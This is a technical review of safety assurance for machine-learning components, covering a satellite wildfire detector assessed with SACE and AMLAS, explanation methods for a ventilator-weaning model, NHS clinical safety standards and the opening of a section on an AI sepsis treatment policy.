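The team identified two hazards. The emergency services could miss a fire, which would grow before crews arrived, or the system could send them to a fire that does not exist. False alerts can draw crews away from a real fire, and operators who receive too many may start to ignore the service or switch it off.

| Hazard | Requirement on the whole system | Requirement on the model |
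|---|---|---|
| Missed fire | Locate an active wildfire to within 200 m | Every point of the mask is less than 6 pixels (180 m) outside the real fire's boundary |
| Missed fire | Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Missed fire | Identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellites image | Detect 95% of real fires that meet a published standard for active fire in satellite data |
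| False alert | Give no more false alerts than FIRMS, which averages 52 a month | Report fire in a frame without one no more than 52 times a month |

The model must also meet these limits across a list of land types, fire sizes, fire intensities, cloud levels, times of day and seasons.

The three-hour limit puts no requirement on the model because meeting it depends mostly on how often a satellite passes and how fast the alert travels. Each image covers 32.5 by 19.6 km, while Oregon is more than 500 km across. Even a perfect model would report a fire late if no satellite had photographed that part of the state in time.

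The team also derived requirements for the training data. The images had to resemble those from the planned camera, include scenes with and without fire, and cover combinations of the listed conditions. The labels, which mark where the fire is in each image, could extend no more than 6 pixels beyond the real fire. This label tolerance is a weakness in the derivation, because testers measure the model's error against the labels. A mask 5 pixels outside a label that is itself 5 pixels out could be 300 m from the fire and still pass. To guarantee that masks stay within 200 m of the fire, the team would have had to divide the 6 pixels between the labels and the model.

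Turning the first hazard into an accuracy requirement also narrowed it. The 95% requirement applies only to fires that the satellites image, and the model's list of conditions excludes night-time, low-intensity fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 m. But most fires start small, and some start at dusk, so the three-hour limit could pass before the model is expected to detect them. These exclusions may be sensible for one component, but they leave a residual risk that other parts of the emergency response have to cover.

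### Arguing safety for the whole system with SACE

Hawkins and his co-authors left the safety case for the whole wildfire system out of their paper. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for building one. The top claim in SACE is that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument then splits into one branch for operation inside a defined operating context and another for operation outside it.

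The inside branch starts with a description of what the system does autonomously, where it does it and what situations it may meet. Engineers identify hazardous scenarios by combining a situation, the state of the environment and a decision by the system. In one scenario, a satellite might pass over farmland with a hot metal roof below, and the model reports a fire. The engineers then write a *safe operating concept*, which specifies how the system must behave to control these scenarios, and break it down into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. At each level they have to show that the design meets the requirements and that any new ways of failing are under control.

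The outside branch would matter a great deal here because the model raises many false alarms over cities, as the tests later showed, and Oregon includes the city of Portland. SACE requires evidence that the system can recognise the boundary of its operating context, cross it safely and minimise risk outside it. A satellite could compare its position with a map and hold back alerts over built-up land. But it would then send no alerts about fires at the edge of a city, where they threaten the most homes, so the argument would need to show that someone else was monitoring those areas.

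SACE has eight stages: operating context, hazardous scenarios, safe operating concept, requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the context, and verification. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revised the verification stage and its argument pattern. The guidance covers work done before deployment, so a team needs other methods to manage safety afterwards. It also assumes somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe" and treats the ethics of that definition as a separate matter.

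### The six stages of AMLAS

When the breakdown reaches a machine learning component, the work moves from SACE to its companion method, AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, each with an argument pattern to fill in. Habli and colleagues later placed SACE and AMLAS inside a wider argument that also covers ethics and general-purpose AI.

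| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component, supported by the later stages |
| 2. Requirements | The model requirements correctly translate the system requirements, and the model meets them | Expert review or simulation, and the results of stage 5 |
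| 3. Data | The data for development and verification are sufficient | Justified data requirements, a log of how the team obtained the data, and checks on the data |
| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in a sufficient way | Internal test results and a log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen | Independent tests, mathematical proof, or both |
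| 6. Deployment | The system requirements still hold once the model is part of the system | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour |

The 2021 guidance was mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version of the guidance with a worked example on recognising road signs. It is still primarily for conventional models, not generative ones such as large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

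In the wildfire case, the scoping argument contains an explicit assumption that the system requirements are correct. For the second stage, the team gave a written rationale for each model requirement. *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management* (Hawkins, 2023) names specifying the requirements and showing that the data were sufficient as the hardest parts of assuring machine learning.

The training images were Landsat-8 satellite images of South America from 2018. Automated rules had produced the labels, and the team knew that these rules could wrongly label intense heat in cities as wildfire. They compared some labels with the images by eye and accepted a small level of error. The data requirements also called for a resolution representative of the planned camera. That camera can resolve 10 m per pixel at best, whereas a Landsat-8 pixel covers 30 m. The published evaluation reports that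 image size and spectral range matched but does not discuss resolution.

**Learning.** The developers used a U-Net, a neural network that classifies individual pixels. A version trained on tiles of 128 by 128 pixels missed significant areas of fire, so they switched to tiles of 48 by 48.

They judged the model by *intersection over union*, which divides the area shared by the mask and the label by the total area that either covers. A perfect mask scores 1, and a blank one scores 0 for fire. They could not use the share of pixels labelled correctly because few pixels contain fire, so a blank mask would be highly accurate, like the hospital model that never flagged anyone. The model's score, averaged over the fire and non-fire classes, was 0.93 on 1,000 test tiles.

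To compare this with the safety requirements, the team had to convert scores into missed fires and false alarms. They counted a fire as missed if its score was below 0.3, and counted a false alarm if the score for the non-fire area was below 0.99. By these criteria, the model missed 8 fires and raised no false alarms.

Both results are weaker than they look. The team divided the 8 misses by all 1,000 tiles to get an error of 0.8%, but the requirement concerns the share of fires missed. If fewer than 160 of the tiles contained fire, the model missed more than 5% of them and failed the requirement. The rule for false alarms is also lenient. In a tile without fire, the model could wrongly mark up to 23 of the 2,304 pixels, about two hectares, and still score above 0.99, even though the system is supposed to report fires as small as a single pixel.

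Even with a stricter rule, 1,000 tiles would be too few. Finding no false alarms among 1,000 independent tiles is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3% (the 95% upper limit). A full camera frame contains about 1,400 tiles, so at that rate almost every frame would include a false fire. Because the camera takes a frame every five seconds, the satellites would use up their monthly allowance of 52 false alarms in less than five minutes of imaging. The true rate may be far lower, but this test could not show that.

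For verification, a team from another organisation collected new images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, southern New England and the Canadian prairies. They varied the land type, fire size and cloud cover, and didn't tell the developers which images contained fires.

Every urban image failed, with many false detections. Only one other image failed, because the mask did not line up with the real fire, and the team could not explain why. The labels are a likely cause of the urban failures. If the rules that produced them labelled city heat as fire, the model would have learned the same error, and the internal test would have scored it as correct. The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, the project's own account, warns that the 0% false alarm rate depended on these computer-generated labels. More testing on the original data would probably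 have missed the fault that the independent images exposed.

The team responded by recording cities as a limitation on the model's use. That is reasonable, but the model was originally supposed to work on urban land, so the requirement changed to fit the result. The verification images showed only fires less than 30 m long, which were out of scope, or more than 100 m long, so nobody independently tested the sizes in between. The team also found images with fires by searching FIRMS, so fires that FIRMS tends to miss were probably under-represented. Amsterdam's investigation records had a similar selection problem.

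To test deployment, the team ran the model on the intended hardware in a simulated pass over Oregon, using real Landsat-8 images. They had planned to check the detections against FIRMS, but its satellites had photographed the area at a different time from Landsat-8, so they inspected the images by eye and counted errors under three rules for ambiguous pixels.

| Reading of ambiguous pixels | Missed fires | False alarms | False alarms as a share of 921 detections |
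|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 2.9% |
| Critical | 7 | 96 | 10.4% |

The model met the 95% requirement on all three readings. Hawkins and colleagues report that it met the limit of 52 false alarms on the first two readings and "marginally missed" it on the third, although the third reading's 96 false alarms are 85% above the limit. A larger problem is that the limit applies to a month, while they describe the 921 detections as coming from one satellite pass. If a typical pass produced 27 false alarms, the second pass of the month would exceed the limit.

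Reporting all three readings was good practice, since a single count would not have shown how much the result depended on the inspector. But the simulation did not show that the model meets the false alarm requirement, so the safety case should have left that claim open.

### What accuracy on clear images misses

AMLAS requires evidence of *robustness*, meaning that a model still performs well when its inputs differ from the training data. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows why accuracy on ordinary test images is not enough. The researchers trained six models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as ships, dogs and trucks. The models' accuracy on clear images ranged from 47% to 85%. They then added artificial haze to the test images.

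Their formula replaces each pixel value x with (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze and ε is its density from 0 to 1. White haze (C = 1) at a density of 0.5 changes a dark pixel from 0.2 to 0.6 and a bright one from 0.8 to 0.9, which reduces the contrast between them from 0.6 to 0.3. For each image, the program searches for the density at which the model starts to get the answer wrong. It tries 0.5 first, then the midpoint of the upper or lower half depending on whether the model was right, and repeats until the interval is very small.

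Every model became less accurate as haze increased, but at different rates, so beyond a certain density a different model was best. With heavy blur, the models that were most accurate on clear images did worse than the simplest ones. The ranking also changed for German speed-limit signs, where one model was more accurate on clear images (98.8% against 98.4%) but the other was more accurate once the haze density passed about 0.7. A developer who picked a model by its accuracy on clear images could therefore pick one that is less accurate on foggy roads.

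The results of the haze tests also differed from those of a common mathematical measure of robustness, which finds how much every pixel can change before the model's output changes. For one road sign, the model that tolerated larger pixel changes tolerated less haze. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues similarly point out that proving a model withstands pixel changes of up to 0.06 gives its users little information about how it will perform in rain.

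Testing only selected haze densities can miss errors. For one CIFAR-10 image, the search found its first error at a density of 0.365, but a formal verification tool, which checks every density up to a limit, found one at 0.072. The model classified the image correctly again at some densities between the two, and the search skipped the earlier error. Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee, but it is slow and works only for some kinds of model. It also relies on the same haze formula, which assumes that haze is uniform.

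The wildfire team tested several levels of cloud but did not include smoke in their list of conditions, which is an odd omission for a fire detector. According to the University of York account, a separate model from the same project, which maps burnt land, falsely detected damage under thick smoke or cloud. A test like DeepCert's could find the density of smoke at which the fire detector begins to fail, but someone would also need to work out how often smoke that thick occurs over Oregon.

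### How the team justified its thresholds

AMLAS suggests three sources for deciding how much risk to accept: an existing system, published standards, and the views of people who know the setting. The wildfire team relied mainly on an existing system, FIRMS, which misses about 5% of fires and gives about 52 false alerts a month. The new model therefore had to find 95% of fires, and the new service could give no more false alerts than FIRMS. The University of York account describes FIRMS as the "gold standard" for false alarms, and its reasoning is that "equivalent or better performance is safe".

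An existing service is a sensible starting point because fire crews already know how to work with its errors. But the 52 false alerts are for the whole United States, out of about 5,000 detections a month, and the new service was for Oregon. If Oregon accounted for 5% of those detections, FIRMS would give two or three false alerts a month there at the same error rate, and the model's limit would be about 20 times too high. Fire services would probably keep using FIRMS as well, so they would have to deal with false alerts from both.

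Matching FIRMS also doesn't establish that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, since an easy improvement might make the new service much better. The project found one such improvement. The model cannot tell a wildfire from a controlled burn or another source of intense heat, so the designers had the satellite send a compressed image after the text alert, which lets an expert on the ground check what is burning. This could prevent many wasted journeys, but neither published account reports a test of how accurately or quickly experts can judge the images, and the images don't help with fires that the model misses.

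The 200 m and three-hour limits have even less published support. They came from a system safety assessment that Hawkins and colleagues leave out of their paper, so a reader can't tell whether they reflect how fast fires spread in Oregon, how far a crew can see, or what the satellites could achieve. Both limits look demanding beside FIRMS, which locates fires to within 375 m or 1 km and takes three hours just to report a fire that a satellite has already observed.

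The 95% limit also gives every fire equal weight. A model could meet it by finding 95 fires in remote forest and missing the 5 nearest to people's homes. The AMLAS guidance describes the same problem with road signs, where reading a 40 mph limit as 70 is far more dangerous than reading it as 30. The wildfire team could have set a stricter limit for fires near towns, but would have needed to decide how much more a missed fire matters there. Fire services and residents have a better claim to make that decision than the people who built the model.

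## Explanations as safety evidence in a ventilator weaning model

The wildfire team could check its model's output against pictures of fires, but there is no reference as clear for deciding when to take an intensive-care patient off a ventilator, because patients differ and clinicians can disagree about the same patient. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) proposes that explanation methods can fill part of this gap, since they let clinicians judge what a model relies on. The paper tries this on a model that predicts whether a patient is ready to come off the ventilator, and puts the results into a safety argument intended to add detail to general guidance such as AMLAS.

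### The decision and the model

A ventilator pushes air through a tube in the patient's windpipe. If the tube is removed too early (removal is called *extubation*), it may have to be put back urgently, while removing it too late prolongs discomfort and the risk of pneumonia. The team addressed both hazards in one safety requirement: "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Unlike the wildfire requirements, this one has no number, so no test result could show that a model meets it.

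The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The model is a convolutional neural network with 25 inputs, including age, heart rate, sedation level and ventilator settings. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue for the next hour. The team compared the network with five other kinds of model.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
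| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 ± 0.010 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 ± 0.000 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 ± 0.000 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 ± 0.008 |
| Simpler neural network | 0.784 ± 0.031 |
| Random forest | 0.748 ± 0.040 |

Jia and colleagues argue that developers should prefer a model people can read directly, such as logistic regression, if it performs about as well as an opaque one. For ventilator weaning, the readable model performed worse, so they chose the convolutional network and explained it after training.

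The comparison in the table is less reliable than it looks. A random forest averages many decision trees and usually beats a single tree, but here it did worse, so the team may not have tuned the alternatives carefully. The margins, labelled as 95% confidence intervals, can't include the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients, because that uncertainty is never zero. They probably show how much the result varied between training runs. The team also doesn't report the false positive rate, the share of unready patients the model classifies as ready.

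Another weakness of historical records is that they show when staff removed the tube, which may have been later than necessary. A patient who was ready on Tuesday but kept the tube until Thursday looks unready on Tuesday. A model trained on such records can learn to repeat late extubations, which are one of the two hazards.

### Influential training examples

Some patients in the records needed the tube again within 48 hours of its removal. The team suspected that including these *extubation failures* would lead the model to recommend removing the tube too early, so it trained one network with them and one without. Overall accuracy barely changed. The team then randomly picked one of the test patients on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the failures correctly predicted continued ventilation, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to have the tube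 removed.

To find out which training examples had caused the error, they used *influence functions*. These estimate how the model's error on a test case would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on example z changes with each model parameter, and H measures how sharply the total loss curves around the trained parameter values. A positive result means the example makes the test prediction worse.

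A one-parameter model shows the steps. It predicts the average of its training values 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4, and its loss is half the squared error. A test case with a true value of 2 has a loss of 2. Each gradient is the prediction minus the true value, so it is 2 for the test case and −6 for the training value of 10. H is 1, and the influence is −(2 × −6) = 12, so the value of 10 is harmful. Dividing by the four training examples gives an estimate that deleting it would reduce the test loss by 3, but retraining without it reduces the loss by 2. The value of 10 is correctly identified as harmful, but its effect is overstated. The estimate can be less accurate for a neural network, whose loss surface is much less regular.

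For the ventilator patient, the researchers listed the 15 most harmful training examples, three of which were extubation failures. Among the most influential extubation failures, more were harmful than helpful, so the researchers excluded all extubation failures from training.

This is a sensible way to look for faulty data, but it is weak support for the exclusion. The team chose one case on which the two networks disagreed, and the network trained with the failures was wrong. In other disagreements, the other network may have been wrong. Three out of 15 is also hard to interpret without knowing how common failures were in the training data. If they made up 20% of the examples, we would expect three in the list by chance. The exclusion also removes the patients for whom extubation went badly, so the model learns nothing from their cases, even though it will be used on similar patients. The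 team could have tried keeping them with the label "not ready", although that would also produce some wrong labels, because extubation can fail for reasons other than bad timing.

### Feature relevance and clinical credibility

The next claim was that the model relies on clinically relevant information. The team used DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the patient's record and on a reference record, compares the activity of each artificial neuron, and divides the difference in output among the inputs. Averaging the results over the whole dataset gave a ranking for the model. The five most important inputs were:

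1. sedation level
2. the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied
3. the ventilator's mode
4. peak pressure during a breath
5. PEEP, the pressure the ventilator maintains between breaths.

Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. Jia and colleagues compared the ranking with a published weaning checklist and consulted clinicians, who found the ranking credible. They preferred a ranking to extracted rules because clinicians can more easily agree on which factors matter than on exact rules. They cited evidence that a clinician may distrust an extracted rule even when it is 100% accurate on test data.

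The ranking fits just as well with a model that has learned to recognise when staff have already started weaning. Staff set the oxygen fraction, the mode and PEEP themselves, and they turn down the support as they prepare to remove the tube. Such a model would predict the next hour accurately and look clinically sensible, but would tell staff little they didn't already know. One check would be to test the model only on patients whose settings had not changed for several hours.

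A credible ranking is modest evidence that a model is sound. Suppose clinicians would accept the rankings from 90% of sound models and 70% of models that rely on a shortcut. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, a ranking that clinicians accept would raise the probability that the model is sound from 50% to only 56%, while a ranking they reject would lower it to 25%. Under these invented figures, a rejected ranking is stronger evidence of a shortcut than an accepted ranking is of a sound model.

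The near-zero scores for ethnicity and gender do not show that the model is fair either. As in Amsterdam, other inputs and error rates can still differ between groups. An average score can also hide a large effect on a small group. If age contributed 0.4 for 5% of patients and nothing for everyone else, its average would be 0.02.

The choice of reference also affects the ranking. The team set every input in the reference record to its lowest value in the data, a combination that no real patient is likely to have. For example, a model might add 0.06 to its readiness score for each point of alertness and subtract 0.02 for each unit of PEEP. For a patient with an alertness of 0 and a PEEP of 5, a reference with an alertness of −5 and a PEEP of 0 gives contributions of 0.30 from alertness and −0.10 from PEEP, so alertness looks three times as important. For the same model and patient, a more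 typical reference of −1 and 10 gives contributions of 0.06 and 0.10, so PEEP ranks first.

### Distance to a counterfactual

The researchers also wanted to show that the model was *robust*, meaning that small changes in its inputs would not reverse its prediction. They measured how much a patient's record would have to change to reach the nearest counterfactual example, a similar record that gets the opposite prediction. The larger this distance, the more robust the model.

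Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. One counterfactual might change three inputs by one standard deviation each, and another might change a single input by two. The second is nearer by L1 distance, which adds up the changes (3 versus 2), but the first is nearer by L2, the straight-line distance (1.7 versus 2). Jia and colleagues recommend L2 because earlier work suggests that robustness under L2 carries over to the other measures.

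They used a program called DiCE to generate three counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman whose score of 0.93 meant continued ventilation.

| | Patient | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trial of breathing unaided | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | Original | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Oxygen supplied | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
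| Patient's own breaths per minute | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Number of inputs changed | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

At least five inputs changed in each example, so the paper concludes that the prediction is robust for this patient, but that one patient isn't enough to establish robustness for the whole model.

The evidence is weak even for this patient. A generated counterfactual shows that the prediction can change at that distance from the patient's record, but the program may have missed a closer one. All three examples share a lower PEEP, a completed breathing trial and a new mode. The third adds only a fall in blood oxygen saturation from 98% to 96% and a rise in the volume of each breath from 541 to 560. Those look minor, so the three shared changes might be enough to change the prediction. The researchers could have checked by running the model on a record with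 only those three changes.

The first and third examples also describe very odd patients. Each has completed a trial of breathing unaided but takes no breaths of her own, and each still receives pure oxygen. A patient who needs pure oxygen would not normally be a candidate for extubation, though staff may give it briefly before removing the tube. Either the model has a fault that clinicians should know about, or DiCE searched among combinations that do not occur. If the combinations do not occur, the distance is weak evidence about real patients. This was arguably the most useful result of the exercise, but it appears in the safety argument only as support for robustness.

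A high robustness score isn't always desirable. A model that gave every patient the same answer would have no counterfactuals, so no change to the inputs could alter its prediction. A good model should change its prediction when a patient completes a breathing trial.

### The safety argument

The argument's top claim is that the model meets the timely extubation requirement. The argument breaks this claim down by development phase into four supporting claims, and breaks the fourth down further.

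| Claim | Support | Does an explanation method supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The data are conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | Left open | No |
| 2. The choice of algorithm considers the trade-off between performance and explainability | AUC comparison | No |
| 3. Model learning reflects the safety requirement | Analysis of influential examples; more needed | Yes |
| 4. Verification and validation show that the model meets the requirement | Claims 4a to 4d | In part |
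| 4a. The software is technically valid | Left open | No |
| 4b. The model performs well | AUC comparison | No |
| 4c. The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient, with reasons for using DiCE; more needed | Yes |
| 4d. The model relies on a valid clinical association | Feature ranking, with reasons for using DeepLIFT, clinical literature and expert review | Yes |

Marking the open claims is good practice. The paper states plainly that the evidence doesn't justify using the model on patients, and no hospital had done so. Clinical trials will often be necessary as well.

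Even with the gaps filled, the argument would have a structural problem. The wildfire requirements started from missed fires and false alerts, but this argument has no branch for premature or late extubation. A team could complete every line without counting how often the model would have a tube removed too soon. The second claim is true as soon as someone has considered the trade-off, even if they made a bad choice. The AUC comparison shows that the network is better than five alternatives but doesn't establish that it is good enough.

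### The spider diagram

Jia and colleagues also use a *spider diagram* to show how explainability relates to safety as a whole. Its six axes are performance, data management, human-machine interface, robustness, explainability and other safety-specific controls. A developer would mark the system's score on each axis and join the marks into a hexagon. Jia and colleagues treat the area inside as a heuristic evaluation of safety, and suggest that, in theory, an area that covered every relevant dimension would be a good basis for assurance.

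The geometry does not support this. With scores r₁ to r₆ and equal angles between the axes, the area is

(√3/4) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₆ + r₆r₁).

The diagram's area depends on the order of its axes because each score is multiplied by its neighbours. Suppose a system scores 1 on three dimensions and 0.2 on the other three. With the high scores side by side, the products add up to 2.48, or 41% of the maximum of 6. With high and low scores alternating, they add up to 1.2, or 20%, so the area is about half as large even though the scores are the same.

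The scales matter as much. The convolutional network has an AUC of 0.923 and logistic regression has 0.827. In an invented example, their explainability scores are 0.75 and 0.90, both models score 0.8 on the other four axes, and performance and explainability are not adjacent. The model with the higher sum of performance and explainability then has the larger hexagon. Logistic regression does, with 1.727 against 1.673. But an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the performance axis could reasonably run from 0.5 to 1. The performance scores would then become 0.846 and 0.654, and the network would have the larger hexagon, with a sum of 1.596 against 1.554.

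The area also lets strength on one axis make up for failure on another. A system that scores 0 on robustness and 1 on everything else still gets two-thirds of the maximum area. A minimum score for each dimension would avoid this, and would not depend on how the axes are drawn. The paper calls the diagram heuristic and says that several dimensions still lack good measures. The diagram works well as a checklist of what to examine.

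### Objections to the methods themselves

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable in safety assurance but cannot assure safety by themselves. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate these methods, and cite two comparisons of image explanation methods whose results conflicted for one method. They also cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations added after training "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. Her argument is too strong to apply to every use of explanations, since a simplified one can still reveal a fault.

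Explanation methods can disagree even when they all work correctly. For example, a model might recommend continued ventilation if a patient is heavily sedated or needs high pressure. If a patient meets both conditions, a method that removes one input at a time and records the change scores both inputs zero, because either is enough for the recommendation. SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Whichever is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each scores 0.5. The methods measure different things, and a safety case has to specify which one matters. The ventilator argument usefully gives reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, but running a second method would have shown whether the ranking depended on that choice.

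**A developer can manipulate an explanation.** SHAP and a similar method, LIME, usually work by altering a record and observing how the model responds. Many altered records don't resemble any real patient, so a developer could add a component that detects them and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying an objectionable rule to real patients. The explanation would then mostly describe the harmless rule. DeepLIFT reads the network's internal activity, so this trick doesn't transfer directly, but a developer could still try several references and report the one that gives the most credible ranking. An assessor should therefore be able to choose the explanation method and its settings, and run the method on the deployed model.

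A feature attribution cannot always show whether a small change to an input would raise or lower the model's score. DeepLIFT, SHAP and several other methods are *complete*, which means that the contributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the reference score. Suppose a model has PEEP as its only input, with a reference score of 0.3 at a PEEP of 0 and a score of 0.9 for a patient at 10. Any complete method must attribute 0.6 to PEEP, whether the score rises steadily through 10 or peaks at 8 and is falling by 10. Lowering PEEP to 9 would reduce the score in the first case and raise it in the second, so no complete method can distinguish the two. Running the model at 9 would test the change directly. Impossibility theorems for feature attribution establish this kind of limit for richer models with many inputs.

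**An explanation describes the model, not the patient.** CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub on causality in healthcare, gives the example of a model that flags a patient for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. A clinician may wrongly read this as evidence that sepsis caused the low pressure. In another example, a model correctly identified a brain tumour from a scan, but the explanation highlighted the patient's eyeball. The explanation was useful here because accuracy alone would not have exposed the shortcut.

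The same limit applies to Jia and colleagues' suggestion that counterfactuals could help clinicians plan how to prepare a patient for weaning. Lowering PEEP may reduce the model's score without making the patient better able to breathe, so clinicians would still need a causal estimate of its effect.

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of how the model reached a decision would not justify that decision. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) distinguish describing how a prediction arose from giving good reasons for it, and argue that the reasons must come from the people who chose the data and trained the model. In the ventilator case, for example, the team would need to defend its decision to exclude extubation failures.

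### Whether explanations help clinicians decide

The evidence discussed so far is gathered before deployment. If clinicians also see explanations at the bedside, a safety case would need to show that the explanations improve their decisions.

In March 2025, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gathered views on explanations from clinicians, developers, academics and officials. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* records support for explanations as a way to catch errors and override bad recommendations with confidence. Participants also worried that too much detail could overload clinicians, that a little knowledge could make them overconfident, and that they might doubt their own judgement when they disagreed with a model. The report notes that users can make mistakes in interpreting the explanation itself, and it recommends careful testing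 with them. These are informed opinions, and the workshop did not measure anyone's decisions.

A test would have to separate good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose a model is right about extubation for 80 of 100 patients. Without explanations, clinicians follow 70% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. They decide correctly for 62 patients, following good advice for 56 and rejecting bad advice for 6. With explanations, they follow 90% and decide correctly for 74, but they also follow 18 bad recommendations instead of 14. If most of those 18 are premature extubations, patients could be worse off even though accuracy, confidence and acceptance all went up. Helpful explanations would make clinicians more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad. A trial can detect that only if it includes enough cases in which the model is wrong.

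### The English clinical safety standards

Two NHS standards would apply if a hospital in England adopted the ventilator model. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use them. Both require a process for managing clinical risk, a clinical safety case, and a *hazard log* that records each hazard and its controls. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and signs off the system.

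DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2009, and the current versions are from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, they do not adequately address the risks of AI. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported that a review began in December 2024. Eleven focus groups followed in 2025, and all of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England plans to publish a response setting out its approach before it issues new versions.

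The consultation has no question about explanations. Its only question specifically about AI is whether the implementation guidance should cover it, although respondents can propose missing requirements under another question. NHS England says changes to the standards themselves will probably come from a different part of the questionnaire, so AI might end up in the guidance but not the requirements. That distinction may soon matter more, because health bodies currently have a legal duty only to "have regard" to the standards, but recent legislation lets future versions impose a duty to comply, including on suppliers.

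Regulation of AI as a medical device is changing separately. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reported in October 2026 that the government had accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission, including one to shift from one-off approval towards monitoring throughout a product's life.

### A proposal to build explanations into the standards

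Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*. The framework uses explanations without changing what the standards require. It assigns explanation results to documents at five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Evidence | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Overall feature rankings and bias checks | Hazard log |
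| Validation and verification | Explanations of individual cases, compared with clinical expectations | Clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' review of whether explanations are usable | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | A summary that links findings to remaining risks | Clinical safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Changes in explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

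For example, in a simulated sepsis warning system, a SHAP analysis shows that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it could miss unusual cases. The team records this in the hazard log, adds data and retrains the model. A second analysis shows a better balance, and the team includes this analysis in the safety case as validation evidence.

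The first half of the example uses an explanation well, because it uses an odd ranking to identify a specific hazard to investigate. The second half is weaker, because the hazard was that the model would miss unusual cases, and a more balanced ranking doesn't show that it now finds them. The team should measure sensitivity on such patients before and after retraining. Otherwise, developers could adjust a model until its explanation looked right and leave the hazard in place.

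Gigiu recognises several of these limits. SHAP and LIME can give different results depending on sampling and configuration, so under the framework teams should report how stable their explanations are and keep them under version control. The framework uses explanations as corroboration alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. But it sets no threshold for when an explanation is too unstable to use, and nobody has tried it in a working NHS service.

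A hospital can monitor a model's explanations after release without waiting for patients' outcomes. If a ward changes its usual PEEP setting, the pattern of attributions may shift within days. But an unchanged model's explanations depend only on the records it receives. Suppose a new sedative lets patients breathe well at a level of sedation that used to mean they weren't ready for weaning. If the sedation scores look the same as before, the explanations will too, even as the model keeps patients on the ventilator longer than they need.

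## Causal inference and dose limits in an AI policy for treating sepsis

The ventilator model only predicts whether a patient is ready. A model that recommends drug doses relies on a stronger claim, because following its advice changes what happens to the patient. Researchers have built such models for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient.

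In 2018 a team led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. It is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state a patient may be in. The team reported that its policy had a reliably higher average value than the treatment clinicians gave. This is a causal claim that covers many treatments patients never received.

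### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, but trying doses on patients would have been dangerous, so the team used records of 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, the database also used for the ventilator model. It divided up to 72 hours of each patient's care into four-hour steps, described each step with 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and sorted the steps into 750 states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and minus 100 if the patient died.

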